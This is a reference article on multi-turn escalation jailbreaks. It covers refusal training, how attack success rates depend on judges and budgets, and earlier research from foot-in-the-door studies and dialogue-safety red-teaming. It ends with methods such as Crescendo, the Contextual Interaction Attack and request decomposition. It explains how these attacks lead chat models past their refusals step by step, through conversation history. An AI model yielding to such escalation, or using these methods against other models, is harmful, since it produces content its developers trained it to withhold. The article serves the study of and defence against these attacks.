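# Multi-turn escalation jailbreaks: how often the same weakness was rediscovered

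## Refusal training, conversations and what would count as a new weakness

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a chat model to produce an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a multi-turn escalation jailbreak, the attacker starts with a mild question near the forbidden subject, then asks for a little more in each message, building on what the model has already written, until the model gives an answer it would have refused to give if asked directly. A turn here means one user message and the model's reply.

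Jailbreaks spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the early ones fitted into a single message. The first systematic account of why they worked, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), defined an attack as one modified prompt and listed the effectiveness of multi-round interactions as an open question. Within a year, *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presented the escalation attack Crescendo and criticized existing benchmarks for covering only single-turn jailbreaks. Other named attacks followed, and *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks in one benchmark.

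Each new attack was reported with a success rate, often higher than the last, but a higher rate does not necessarily mean the attack exposed a new weakness. That depends on how a chat model receives a conversation, what developers train it to refuse, and how researchers count a success.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

The model itself keeps nothing between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model assembles the whole conversation so far, and the model writes a continuation of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's guide for developers, calls the interface stateless for this reason: the developer sends the full history with every request. (A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes instead.)

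Zhang and colleagues give a notation that serves for everything that follows. Let *q*ₜ be the attacker's message at turn *t* and *r*ₜ the reply. The history before turn *t* is the list of earlier exchanges,

*H*ₜ₋₁ = (*q*₁, *r*₁), …, (*q*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁),

and the target model *M*, the model under attack, produces

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁).

If *x* is the harmful goal, a direct request is the special case *M*(*x* | *H*₀), where the history *H*₀ is empty. An escalation attack sends a series of messages *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, where *q*₁ is not *x*, to get the forbidden content in a later reply.

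*H* includes the model's own earlier replies, so the model wrote part of the text that steers its final answer. Russinovich and colleagues use this to explain Crescendo, since language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. A filter that checks only the user's messages would be checking only mild questions.

Anyone who sends the conversation history can also shorten or rewrite it, and Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude. OpenAI's API reference says that messages with the assistant role are presumed to be the model's own earlier output. Editing the history allows backtracking, in which an attacker deletes a refused message and tries another, so that the refusal never enters *H*. Experimenters can also cut, reorder or replace earlier turns and observe what happens to the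 last reply.

The literature uses "multi-turn" for two different procedures that both involve many messages. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) separates iterative attacks, which revise one prompt over many attempts, from attacks that exploit the meaning of the conversation so far. In the notation above, an iterative attack makes many calls of the form *M*(*q* | *H*₀), each with a fresh, empty history, while an escalation attack lets *H* grow.

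### Refusal training and the hypothesis under examination

Developers build a chat model in stages. They pretrain a network to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it to follow instructions and to decline certain categories of request, using the preferences of human raters and feedback from other models. Teaching the model to decline is called refusal training, and it has a measurable effect on plain requests. Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. When they sent 32 harmful prompts unaltered to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none.

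The hypothesis that recurs in the escalation literature combines a claim about data with a claim about learning. The first is that the examples in refusal training are mostly single, explicit requests. The second is that a model trained on such examples learns to refuse similar requests, but the refusal carries over poorly to a request whose harm emerges only across several turns. Either claim could be true without the other. Developers might include many conversations in refusal training and still get poor carry-over, or include few and find that refusal generalises anyway.

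Wei and colleagues stated the idea in general form and named it *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When an input draws on those abilities, the model responds, in their phrase, "but without safety considerations." Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 in pretraining to follow encoded instructions, and it complied with 34% of the 32 harmful prompts in that form. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable, complying with 3%, mainly because it could not understand the input.

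Extending this to conversations takes a further step. A Base64 string is unlike anything in a refusal dataset, whereas the messages in an escalation attack look like ordinary questions, most of which a well-trained model should answer if they came alone. Only the sequence is unusual, and experiments have to settle whether a sequence of familiar messages counts as unfamiliar input for a given model.

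Wei and colleagues also proposed a second failure mode, *competing objectives*, which might explain escalation just as well. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Once a reply has started to comply, pretraining strongly favours continuing over abruptly reversing. A conversation that has already escalated most of the way to harmful content could have a similar effect. If mismatched generalization is the cause, refusal training that includes escalating conversations should fix much of the weakness. If competing objectives are the cause, Wei and colleagues would expect more data to help less, since they place the root cause in the training objective.

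Neither account has been firmly established. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of proprietary models and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis, and researchers did not sufficiently understand why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates mismatched generalization as overfitting to the patterns that limited safety training data happened to contain.

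Some support comes from outside the study of attacks. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a person in distress, to whom ChatGPT might first give the right hotline and, many messages later, an answer that goes against its safeguards. In May 2026 the company announced updates to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. The person in distress is not attacking the model, which suggests that the problem is not caused only by clever adversaries. But the example is mainly about length, and a long conversation does not necessarily escalate.

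### Attack success rate, judge and budget

Papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate, or ASR. The name misleads slightly. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the figure usually gives the share of harmful *goals* that the attacker reached, however many separate attacks each goal took. For *n* goals and at most *K* scored replies per goal,

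ASR = (number of goals for which at least one of the *K* replies counts as a success) / *n*.

Two things in this formula vary from paper to paper. One is who decides what "counts as a success", and the other is *K*.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may be a human reader, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight single-turn attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. An attack that translates the request into a language rare in training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but in 4 (2.7%) under a language model that scored refusal, specificity and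 convincingness. For one target model, 31 of 50 replies merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful information. Nguyen and colleagues also could not rank the judges from lenient to strict. A different attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, had a success rate of zero under a trained classifier and 37.3% under the language model.

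Errors by the judge can also create a difference between two target models where none exists. Suppose the true success rate is *α*, the judge recognises a real success with probability TPR, and it wrongly passes a failure with probability FPR. For one reply per goal the expected score is

E(ASR) = TPR · *α* + FPR · (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have *α* = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Working backwards, this happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. For escalation attacks, there is also a choice of what to judge. Zhang and colleagues note that a judge may read only the last reply or the whole history, and that a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful material earlier.

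The budget is how many turns, retries, restarts and strategies an attack may use. Its effect is easiest to see with independent attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.2 and *K* = 10 this gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. The same attack on the same target therefore has an ASR of 20% in a paper that allows one attempt and 89% in a paper that allows ten. Readers learn almost nothing from comparing the two rates unless they know how many attempts each paper allowed.

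The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every goal is equally hard. Either assumption may be false, and the second matters a good deal. All three rows below use the same 20% average success rate for a single attempt.

| How the 20% arises | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| Half the goals succeed 40% of the time, half never | 20% | 39% | 46% | 50% |
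| One goal in five always succeeds, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

So nobody can work out by arithmetic alone what one paper's success rate would be with another paper's number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues asked two Llama 2 chat models the same 100 harmful questions under 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). But the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, because success had spread from a few very easy questions to many that succeeded only occasionally. Adaptive attacks, which choose each message after seeing the last reply, complicate the comparison further. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-duplicate prompts, independent samples and adaptive attacks all produce different curves, and that single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn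 rates measure different things.

Comparisons of attack success rates can mislead when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a method that changes only the sampling settings scored 0.89 with 392 replies per goal, while an optimised suffix attack scored 0.31 with one. With 392 replies, a goal with a 1% chance of success per reply succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran two single-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same judge. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses an attacker model to write and refine prompts, led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls to the target. Best-of-N, which resamples random variations of the prompt, led by 96.0% to 91.5% after a hundred. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes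 that the usual single figure also omits how many queries each success took, counting a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget.

Attempts are even harder to count for escalation attacks, because "one attempt" might mean a message or a conversation. A ten-turn conversation with up to three retries per turn can use forty messages to the target, and trying five strategies this way can take two hundred messages for a single success on one goal. More messages also give a lenient judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge has a 2% false-positive rate per reply and its errors are independent, fifty harmless replies will contain at least one false success about 64% of the time.

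### Three kinds of contribution and four tests

A paper that introduces an attack may contribute a new weakness, meaning a way for the target to fail that would remain after a developer had dealt with all the known ones. It may contribute a better search, which finds more instances of a known weakness, or finds them with fewer resources or without human labour. Or it may contribute a measurement: a benchmark, a judge, or a reliable figure for how often a known attack works on current models. All three are worth publishing, and one paper can offer more than one. But when a better search or a looser judge raises the ASR, readers may mistake the rise for evidence of a new weakness.

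Whether a weakness counts as new depends on how finely one divides weaknesses. The best guide seems to be defence, with two attacks exploiting the same weakness to the extent that fixing one fixes the other. This is a matter of degree, so some verdicts will be uncertain. Much broader or narrower definitions are less useful, because nearly every jailbreak since 2023 is an instance of mismatched generalization, and every paper has found a new weakness if each way of phrasing an attack counts as one.

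The rest of this reference applies four tests. They are its own, although other authors have run experiments that bear on each.

*Does the advantage survive equal budgets and judges?* If an attack beats its predecessors only with more restarts or under its own judge, that result does not show that it exploits anything they missed. The comparison should also include simply repeating the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature, and counted at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The judges differed and many of the prompts were not very harmful, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is small enough to make repetition a serious baseline. An attack that passes this test may still not exploit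 a new weakness, since a more efficient search would pass it too.

One way to test whether a multi-turn attack depends on its turns is to flatten the conversation into one message. This replaces *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁) with *M*(*q*\* | *H*₀), where *q*\* carries the content of the whole exchange. If the single message works as well, the turns were a convenient way of writing a single-turn jailbreak, and a defence that handles only conversations would not fix the weakness. If success falls sharply, the history probably contributes something, although flattening also shows the model the whole path at once, which might make the harm easier to recognise regardless of turns. Deleting early turns one at a time is a cleaner test.

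*Do model internals behave differently?* Researchers with access to a model's weights can record its activations, the numerical states it computes while reading, and compare those for a direct request with those for the same request at the end of an escalation. If the internal signs of a harmful request fade over the conversation, something distinct is happening inside the model. Only this one of the four examines mechanism directly, but it mostly excludes the commercial models that people care about most. A difference in activations can also accompany an attack without explaining why it works.

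Training a model against attack A and then trying attack B applies the definition above almost literally. Wei and colleagues saw a version of this in 2023. Claude v1.3 appeared to have been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. Yet at least one of their other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 prompts. This suggests that role-play and the other attacks exploit separate weaknesses, but the training may instead have taught the model to recognise the surface features of role-play and left a shared weakness in place. A defence against A that also stops B is more informative, because that result is hard to explain unless the two attacks have something in common.

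## Gradual escalation before the jailbreak papers, 2019 to 2023

The idea that a small request prepares the way for a larger one predates chat models; psychologists tested it on householders in the 1960s. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers on chatbot safety found that a message can be harmful only because of the conversation around it, that chatbots give more offensive replies as a hostile conversation goes on, and that one language model can hold such a conversation with another. Most of this work concerned rude language rather than dangerous instructions, and most of the systems had not been trained to refuse requests.

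### The foot-in-the-door experiments

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, reported two experiments on residents of Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller claiming to represent a consumers' group telephoned women chosen at random from the directory. One group answered a short survey about household soaps. Another agreed to answer it, but the caller never asked the questions. A third only heard a description of the organisation. Three days later the caller asked all three groups to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify its household products. A control group received only this request.

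In the second experiment, researchers asked some residents to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. They asked others to display a small sign about keeping California beautiful, or to sign a petition on one of the two subjects. Two weeks later, a different team, which did not know what each resident had been asked before, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard.

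| Earlier contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| *Household survey:* answered the questions | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but got no questions | 33.3% |
| Heard a description only | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |
| *Yard sign:* small sign, same subject | 76% |
| Different subject, or a petition | 47% |
| None | under 20% |

These percentages include people who turned down the small request, as Macmillan Learning's teaching article *The safe-driving sign study* points out. In the first experiment, about two thirds agreed to the survey and none of those who refused it agreed to the visit, so roughly 79% of the women who answered the questions must have agreed to the visit. The lower figure, 52.8%, is still fairer to compare with the control group, because people who agree to a survey are probably more agreeable to begin with.

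Jailbreak papers borrow the name "foot-in-the-door" because both techniques start with a small request and build to a larger one, and Russinovich and colleagues make the comparison for Crescendo. The two may have little else in common. The effect on the Palo Alto residents lasted for days and, in the yard-sign experiment, held when a different person made the second request, whereas a chat model has only the text of the current conversation. A small first request on an unrelated subject also more than doubled compliance with the sign. The equivalent experiment on a chat model would open with a harmless request unrelated to the forbidden one, and it's far from obvious that this would help an attacker.

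### Attacks on filters and chatbots, 2019 and 2020

Dialogue-safety research aimed to prevent failures like that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its 2016 launch after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to flag offensive messages written by people, then asked crowdworkers to get past it. A worker scored a point by writing a message that the classifier marked as safe but that the worker thought unacceptable in a friendly online conversation with a stranger. Workers could earn up to five points per round, with two tries for each. After each round the researchers retrained the classifier on the 1,000 messages collected. The average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56, and then to 1.6.

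In a fourth round, workers saw part of an ordinary chat between two people and wrote the next message. The scoring was the same and the classifier was the strongest so far, yet the average score rose to 2.89. Workers could now suggest something offensive without stating it, and in fewer words. For example, an encouraging "yes" is harmless alone but cruel in reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. In an appendix, the share of messages that passed the classifiers rises more sharply, from 18.3% in the third round to 76.8% in the fourth. The 76.8% figure is hard to reconcile with an average score of 2.89, since two tries at that rate would earn nearly the maximum score, but both measures rose.

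Classifiers detected offensive messages better when they also read the preceding conversation, if they were good enough to use it. Dinan and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Their best design scored 59.0 when it read only the last message and 66.4 when it also read the preceding conversation. A much simpler classifier, which averages word vectors, dropped from 37.1 to 23.6 with the extra text.

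This amounts to a small cross-defence experiment, five years before Crescendo. Training on single messages made it much harder to slip single messages through, but part of that protection disappeared when the attack moved into a conversation. The hypothesis about refusal training predicts the same pattern. However, the attacks targeted a filter on what people write, and they involved no escalation, because each worker added only one line to a conversation that other people had already had.

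Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the method to chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot, tried to provoke unsafe replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Xu and colleagues count each message as a turn, so their full 14-turn conversations have seven turns in the sense used here. The chatbot gave at least one offensive reply in 79% of the conversations and three or more in 29%.

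They also fitted a logistic regression that uses the chatbot, the instructions, the worker's experience and the reply's position in the conversation to predict whether a reply is unsafe. The coefficient on position was 0.14, so the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message (e^0.14 ≈ 1.15). If the odds rise at a constant rate, as the regression assumes, they were a little over five times as high at the fourteenth message as at the second.

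That is the pattern escalation attacks exploit, but Xu and colleagues explained it differently. They believed that workers were learning the weaknesses of the particular chatbot they were talking to. If so, a worker who already knew the winning message could have sent it first. Alternatively, the early messages may have changed what the chatbot would write, in which case the winning message would have failed in a new conversation. The regression can't separate these explanations, because the worker's knowledge and the conversation history grow together. Replaying the final message alone would have helped a lot to separate them.

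Mild messages were not generally better than blunt ones at drawing offensive replies. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of safe ones. Xu and colleagues noted that their models often copied the input, and most of the training text came from Reddit. But the rate of unsafe replies rose when new instructions told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. This may be because some of the chatbots had a classifier that profanity triggered.

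The dataset gives a rough idea of how much earlier messages helped detection. On its test set, the best classifier that had not trained on these conversations had an F1 of 61.5. Training on a shortened version, without the earlier messages, raised this to 78.3, and training on the full conversations raised it to 80.8. Xu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial origin of the examples mattered most. Some of the gain presumably came from the similarity between training and test data, but the extra 2.5 points from context suggest that multi-turn data may not be the main thing a safety system lacks. When used to filter one chatbot's replies in this adversarial setting, the classifier raised the share that human evaluators found acceptable from 55% to 94.4%.

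### Attacker models and crowdworkers in 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the crowdworkers with a second language model. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its faults before someone else does. The target was DeepMind's Gopher model, with a prompt that set it up as a conversational assistant. Most of their experiments used single questions, but one part used whole conversations, in which the attacker model wrote each message after reading the exchange so far. In the earlier notation,

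*q*ₜ ~ *p*(· | *H*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the attacker model's probability distribution over possible next messages. Its instructions were to provoke the target subtly, without being too toxic itself. Some conversations opened with a question from the single-question experiments, and others gave the attacker model two examples of successful provocation from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Perez and colleagues generated 4,000 conversations of up to eight turns with each method, along with a set of non-adversarial conversations for comparison, and a classifier judged every reply.

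With each adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, which a test of the first turn alone would have missed. Perez and colleagues also found that the longer the unbroken run of offensive replies, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive, and they recommended stopping such conversations as early as possible. This second finding is weaker evidence that a model's own replies push it further. Conversations that begin with five offensive replies in a row probably have an unusually provocative attacker or subject, so a sixth would be likely even if the first five had no influence.

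By early 2022, researchers had an attacker model that adapted to each reply and an instruction to stay mild, and they had measured a rise in harm over the conversation. They did not give each conversation a specific forbidden goal, and the attacker model got no feedback on whether it was getting closer to one. The target's rules were also fairly easy to break, since only a prompt kept it from being rude.

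Six months later, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested models with real safety training. At Anthropic, they collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models of three sizes, with four levels of protection. The most elaborate protection was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write replies that score well with a preference model, a second model that has learned what people prefer. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size.

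The interface prompted workers for a four-turn conversation on a single topic, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful. The preference model then scored each reply given everything before it, and the worst score became the score for the whole conversation. This gives longer conversations more chances to score badly. It also leaves the main analysis without a breakdown by turn, so although the dataset was the largest of its time, the analysis can't directly confirm or contradict the rise that Perez and colleagues had found. Ganguli and colleagues print two example conversations, and in both the model helps at first and then backs away as the requests become more harmful. Two examples prove little, but they at least show that a safety-trained model of 2022 could detect where a conversation was going.

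Ganguli and colleagues trained the preference model on workers' choices between replies in these attacks, mainly 17,739 attacks on one large model, and then used it for RLHF. At least one developer was therefore using conversations in safety training in 2022, which complicates the claim that refusal training consists mostly of single, explicit requests. The conversations were short, though, and Ganguli and colleagues report asking workers to be creative and avoid obvious profanity, but don't mention asking them to start mildly and build up.

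When four people rated the same attacks from the dataset for success on a five-point scale, their agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Ganguli and colleagues had also informally found attacks that none of the crowdworkers used, including asking the model to play a malevolent character. A technique missing from the nearly 39,000 recorded attempts may therefore still have been familiar to the people running the study, so researchers looking for the origin of an attack should be cautious.

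### Bing's long sessions and the informal record

Long conversations became a public problem in February 2023, when Microsoft opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. In a blog post of 15 February about the first week, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Two days later the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. It began to relax the limits within a week.

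The cap limited only the length of a conversation. It would have stopped an attack that needed six turns, but it also stopped every harmless conversation that needed six, and it still left four or five turns for anyone who could escalate quickly. Microsoft's second explanation is closer to the reasoning in the later attack papers because it concerns the content of the conversation history as well as its length.

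The best-known conversation with Bing from that month is a two-hour chat, available as a transcript, that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described on 16 February. He started with ordinary questions, moved on to the chatbot's rules, and then brought in Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that people hide. Eventually the chatbot listed destructive acts that such a self might want to carry out, and a filter deleted the message. Roose wrote that he had deliberately pushed the system beyond its comfort zone. This is recognisably gradual escalation, a year before Crescendo, though Roose was not presenting a technique. He did not compare this with asking the same question directly at the start, so this one conversation doesn't show that the gradual approach was necessary.

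Other users had very likely done the same thing earlier, and some may have described it. By November 2023, enough people were attacking language models for work or amusement that *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) could develop a theory of the practice from participants' reflections. But later recollections are less reliable for dating a technique than timestamped posts or transcripts. Dated evidence shows that informal escalation goes back at least to February 2023, and any earlier use is a reasonable guess.

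### Multi-step prompting is a different idea

The title of *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (April 2023) seems to describe an escalation attack. The experiment tested whether ChatGPT would reveal 88 frequent and 100 infrequent email addresses. A direct prompt asked for the address. The jailbreak version first sent a jailbreak prompt, collected ChatGPT's response, and then added the request to that exchange. The multi-step version built on this, and two further variants collected several answers and chose among them by giving ChatGPT a multiple-choice question or by majority vote. The results for the 88 frequent addresses were as follows.

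| Method | Replies containing an address | Correct addresses | Correct at least once in five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 (0%) | 7.95% |
| Jailbreak | 46 | 26 (29.55%) | 61.36% |
| Multi-step | 85 | 37 (42.04%) | 79.55% |
| Multi-step, multiple choice | 83 | 51 (57.95%) | 78.41% |
| Multi-step, majority vote | 83 | 52 (59.09%) | 78.41% |

The multi-step prompt made ChatGPT much more willing to answer, but the answers were less accurate. Among replies that contained an address, the share with the right one fell from 57% with the jailbreak prompt to 44% with the multi-step prompt. For the infrequent addresses, ChatGPT answered the multi-step prompt with an address in 97 of 100 cases, and all 97 were wrong. A judge that looked only for refusals would have recorded a 97% success rate on these cases. The improvement in the last two rows comes from choosing among several answers,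 which takes a larger budget but does not exploit a different weakness.

According to the survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), step-by-step reasoning inspired the privacy attack. Language models often solve hard problems better when they work through intermediate steps, and the attack applies this principle to a request that the model would refuse. The attack opens with the jailbreak prompt and keeps the same request throughout, unlike gradual escalation, which begins mildly and changes the request from turn to turn.

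The difference matters for defence as well as for deciding who found the weakness first. Even a filter that reads one message at a time has a fair chance of recognising the jailbreak prompt that opens a multi-step attack.

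## Crescendo and the first papers of early 2024

By the end of 2023, users had escalated conversations with chatbots by hand, and Perez and colleagues had built an attacker model that wrote each message after reading the previous reply. None of that work used a gradual conversation to try to get one specific answer that a commercial model was trained to refuse. In early 2024, three groups did this within about two months of one another, and each claimed to have found something new.

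### Two attacks from February 2024

*Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Contextual Interaction Attack. Given the forbidden request and a few hand-written examples, an auxiliary language model writes a short list of preliminary questions, each harmless alone but closer to the request than the one before. The attacker asks the target model these questions one at a time and then makes the request. Most of the experiments used two preliminary questions, so a typical attack took three turns.

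The claim to novelty rests on where the attack intervenes. A conventional jailbreak leaves the history empty and looks for a rewording *h* of the request *x* that makes *M*(*h*(*x*) | *H*₀) harmful. The Contextual Interaction Attack changes the history, so that the target computes

*M*(*x* | *H*₂), with *H*₂ = (*q*₁, *r*₁), (*q*₂, *r*₂).

Cheng and colleagues call this "a new attack form" and write that attackers had overlooked the conversation history. That description fits the single-message jailbreaks in their comparison, but it fits Perez and colleagues' automated conversations of 2022 less well. Cheng and colleagues do cite Ganguli and colleagues as an example of how developers find weaknesses to train against, and they took 16 of their test requests from the Ganguli dataset.

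A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, and they suggest that a harmless history leads the target to treat the final request as harmless too. This explanation doesn't depend on what refusal training contains. Either of Wei and colleagues' two failure modes could make the target respond this way.

The most useful part of the paper is a set of small experiments on Llama 2 13B. They used 15 requests that had failed when asked directly, with two tries per request, and people judged the replies.

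| What the target received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated questions, then the request | 6.7% |
| Two unrelated questions, then a reworded request | 13.3% |
| A reworded request only | 20.0% |
| Two related questions and the request, all in one message | 40.0% |
| Two related questions in one message, then the request | 73.3% |
| Two related questions in separate messages, then the request | 87.6% |
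| Three related questions in separate messages, then the request | 90.0% |
| Four related questions in separate messages, then the request | 83.3% |
| Two related questions *with the target's answers*, and the request, all in one message | 87.6% |
| The same, with answers written by another model | 93.3% |

Thirty trials can't produce a rate of 87.6%. The correct figure is probably 86.7%, or 26 successes, with two digits swapped. The samples are also too small to distinguish two questions from three, because the results differ by only one trial.

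The results at the top of the table can be compared with Freedman and Fraser's study in Palo Alto, where householders were more than twice as likely to agree to a yard sign after a small, unrelated request. Asking Llama 2 two unrelated questions first didn't help, and a reworded request did slightly worse with them than without. So answering a question doesn't seem to make a model more agreeable in general. Earlier questions help only if they bring relevant text into the conversation.

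The bottom of the table shows an early flattening test, in which Cheng and colleagues put the conversation into one message. When the message contained only the questions, success fell to 40%. When it also contained the answers, it worked as well as the conversation. The answers therefore mattered a great deal, while splitting the text into turns made little difference. In the last row, the answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with weaker safeguards, and Llama 2 complied at least as often. The test covered only 15 requests and one target model, but it suggests that the turns are a way of getting useful text written. The weakness would then be that the target gives weight to such text wherever it came from.

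*Speak Out of Turn*, by Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), describes an attack closer to splitting up a request than to escalating one. The attacker breaks the harmful request into a few milder sub-questions, many of which ask for background or warnings, and in the last message asks the target to combine or invert its earlier answers. The attacker chooses all the questions before the conversation starts, and only the last one uses the target's replies. Zhou and colleagues split the requests in AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, by hand into an average of 2.43 questions each. They also had GPT-4 do this from examples.

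They are much more explicit than Cheng and colleagues about training. They write that the data for supervised safety training, in which a model imitates example answers, typically consists of a single user message and reply. They acknowledge that RLHF and red-teaming include longer conversations, but say that these stay on one topic. That matches the interface Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers. They are therefore describing a lack of training on conversations whose parts look unrelated, which is a narrower claim than "refusal training is single-turn". They based this claim on developers' published descriptions and did not train a model to test it. They also blame competing objectives, arguing that developers train models to follow instructions from one turn to the next, but their experiments don't separate the two causes.

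The results vary as much with the judge as with the attack. The table gives the share of replies or conversations that each judge rated harmful. The last two columns are for GPT-4's automatic sub-questions.

| Target | Request asked directly (GPT-4 as judge) | Sub-questions in one message (GPT-4 as judge) | Sub-questions in separate turns (GPT-4 as judge) | Sub-questions in separate turns (Llama Guard as judge) |
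|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 9.6% | 38.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 12.9% | 74.4% | 12.3% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 62.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 83.1% | 18.3% |

GPT-4 judged separate turns to be far more effective than one message. The hand-written questions gave different rates (such as 22.8% for Claude 2), but they were also more effective than the single message on every target. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' result for questions merged without answers.

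However, Zhou and colleagues asked the judge, GPT-4, whether the *whole conversation* was harmful. Three replies on a forbidden subject contain more that could be judged harmful than one reply does, even if the last answer is no worse. Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, flagged only a tenth to a third as many of the same conversations as GPT-4 did. Zhou and colleagues reviewed some cases by hand and thought GPT-4 was better at detecting harm spread over several turns. They may be right, but the gap between the two counts leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

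They also report that conversations with more turns were more harmful. But they had decided how many sub-questions each request needed, so the longer conversations were about different requests, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an extra turn.

### How Crescendo works

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft released Crescendo in April 2024, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In this attack, the user opens with a general question about the subject of the forbidden task. Each later message refers to what the model has just written and asks for something a little closer to the task, such as an expansion of part of the answer or the same content in another form. If the result is too mild, the user can ask for the same change again.

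The Contextual Interaction Attack and Crescendo both open with mild, related questions. In Cheng and colleagues' attack, the user eventually asks for the forbidden output, but a Crescendo user may never name it. The last message can be a few words that make no sense without the model's previous reply. In the notation, every *q*ₜ depends on *r*ₜ₋₁, and no *q*ₜ has to contain *x*. Russinovich and colleagues consider this the main difficulty for defenders.

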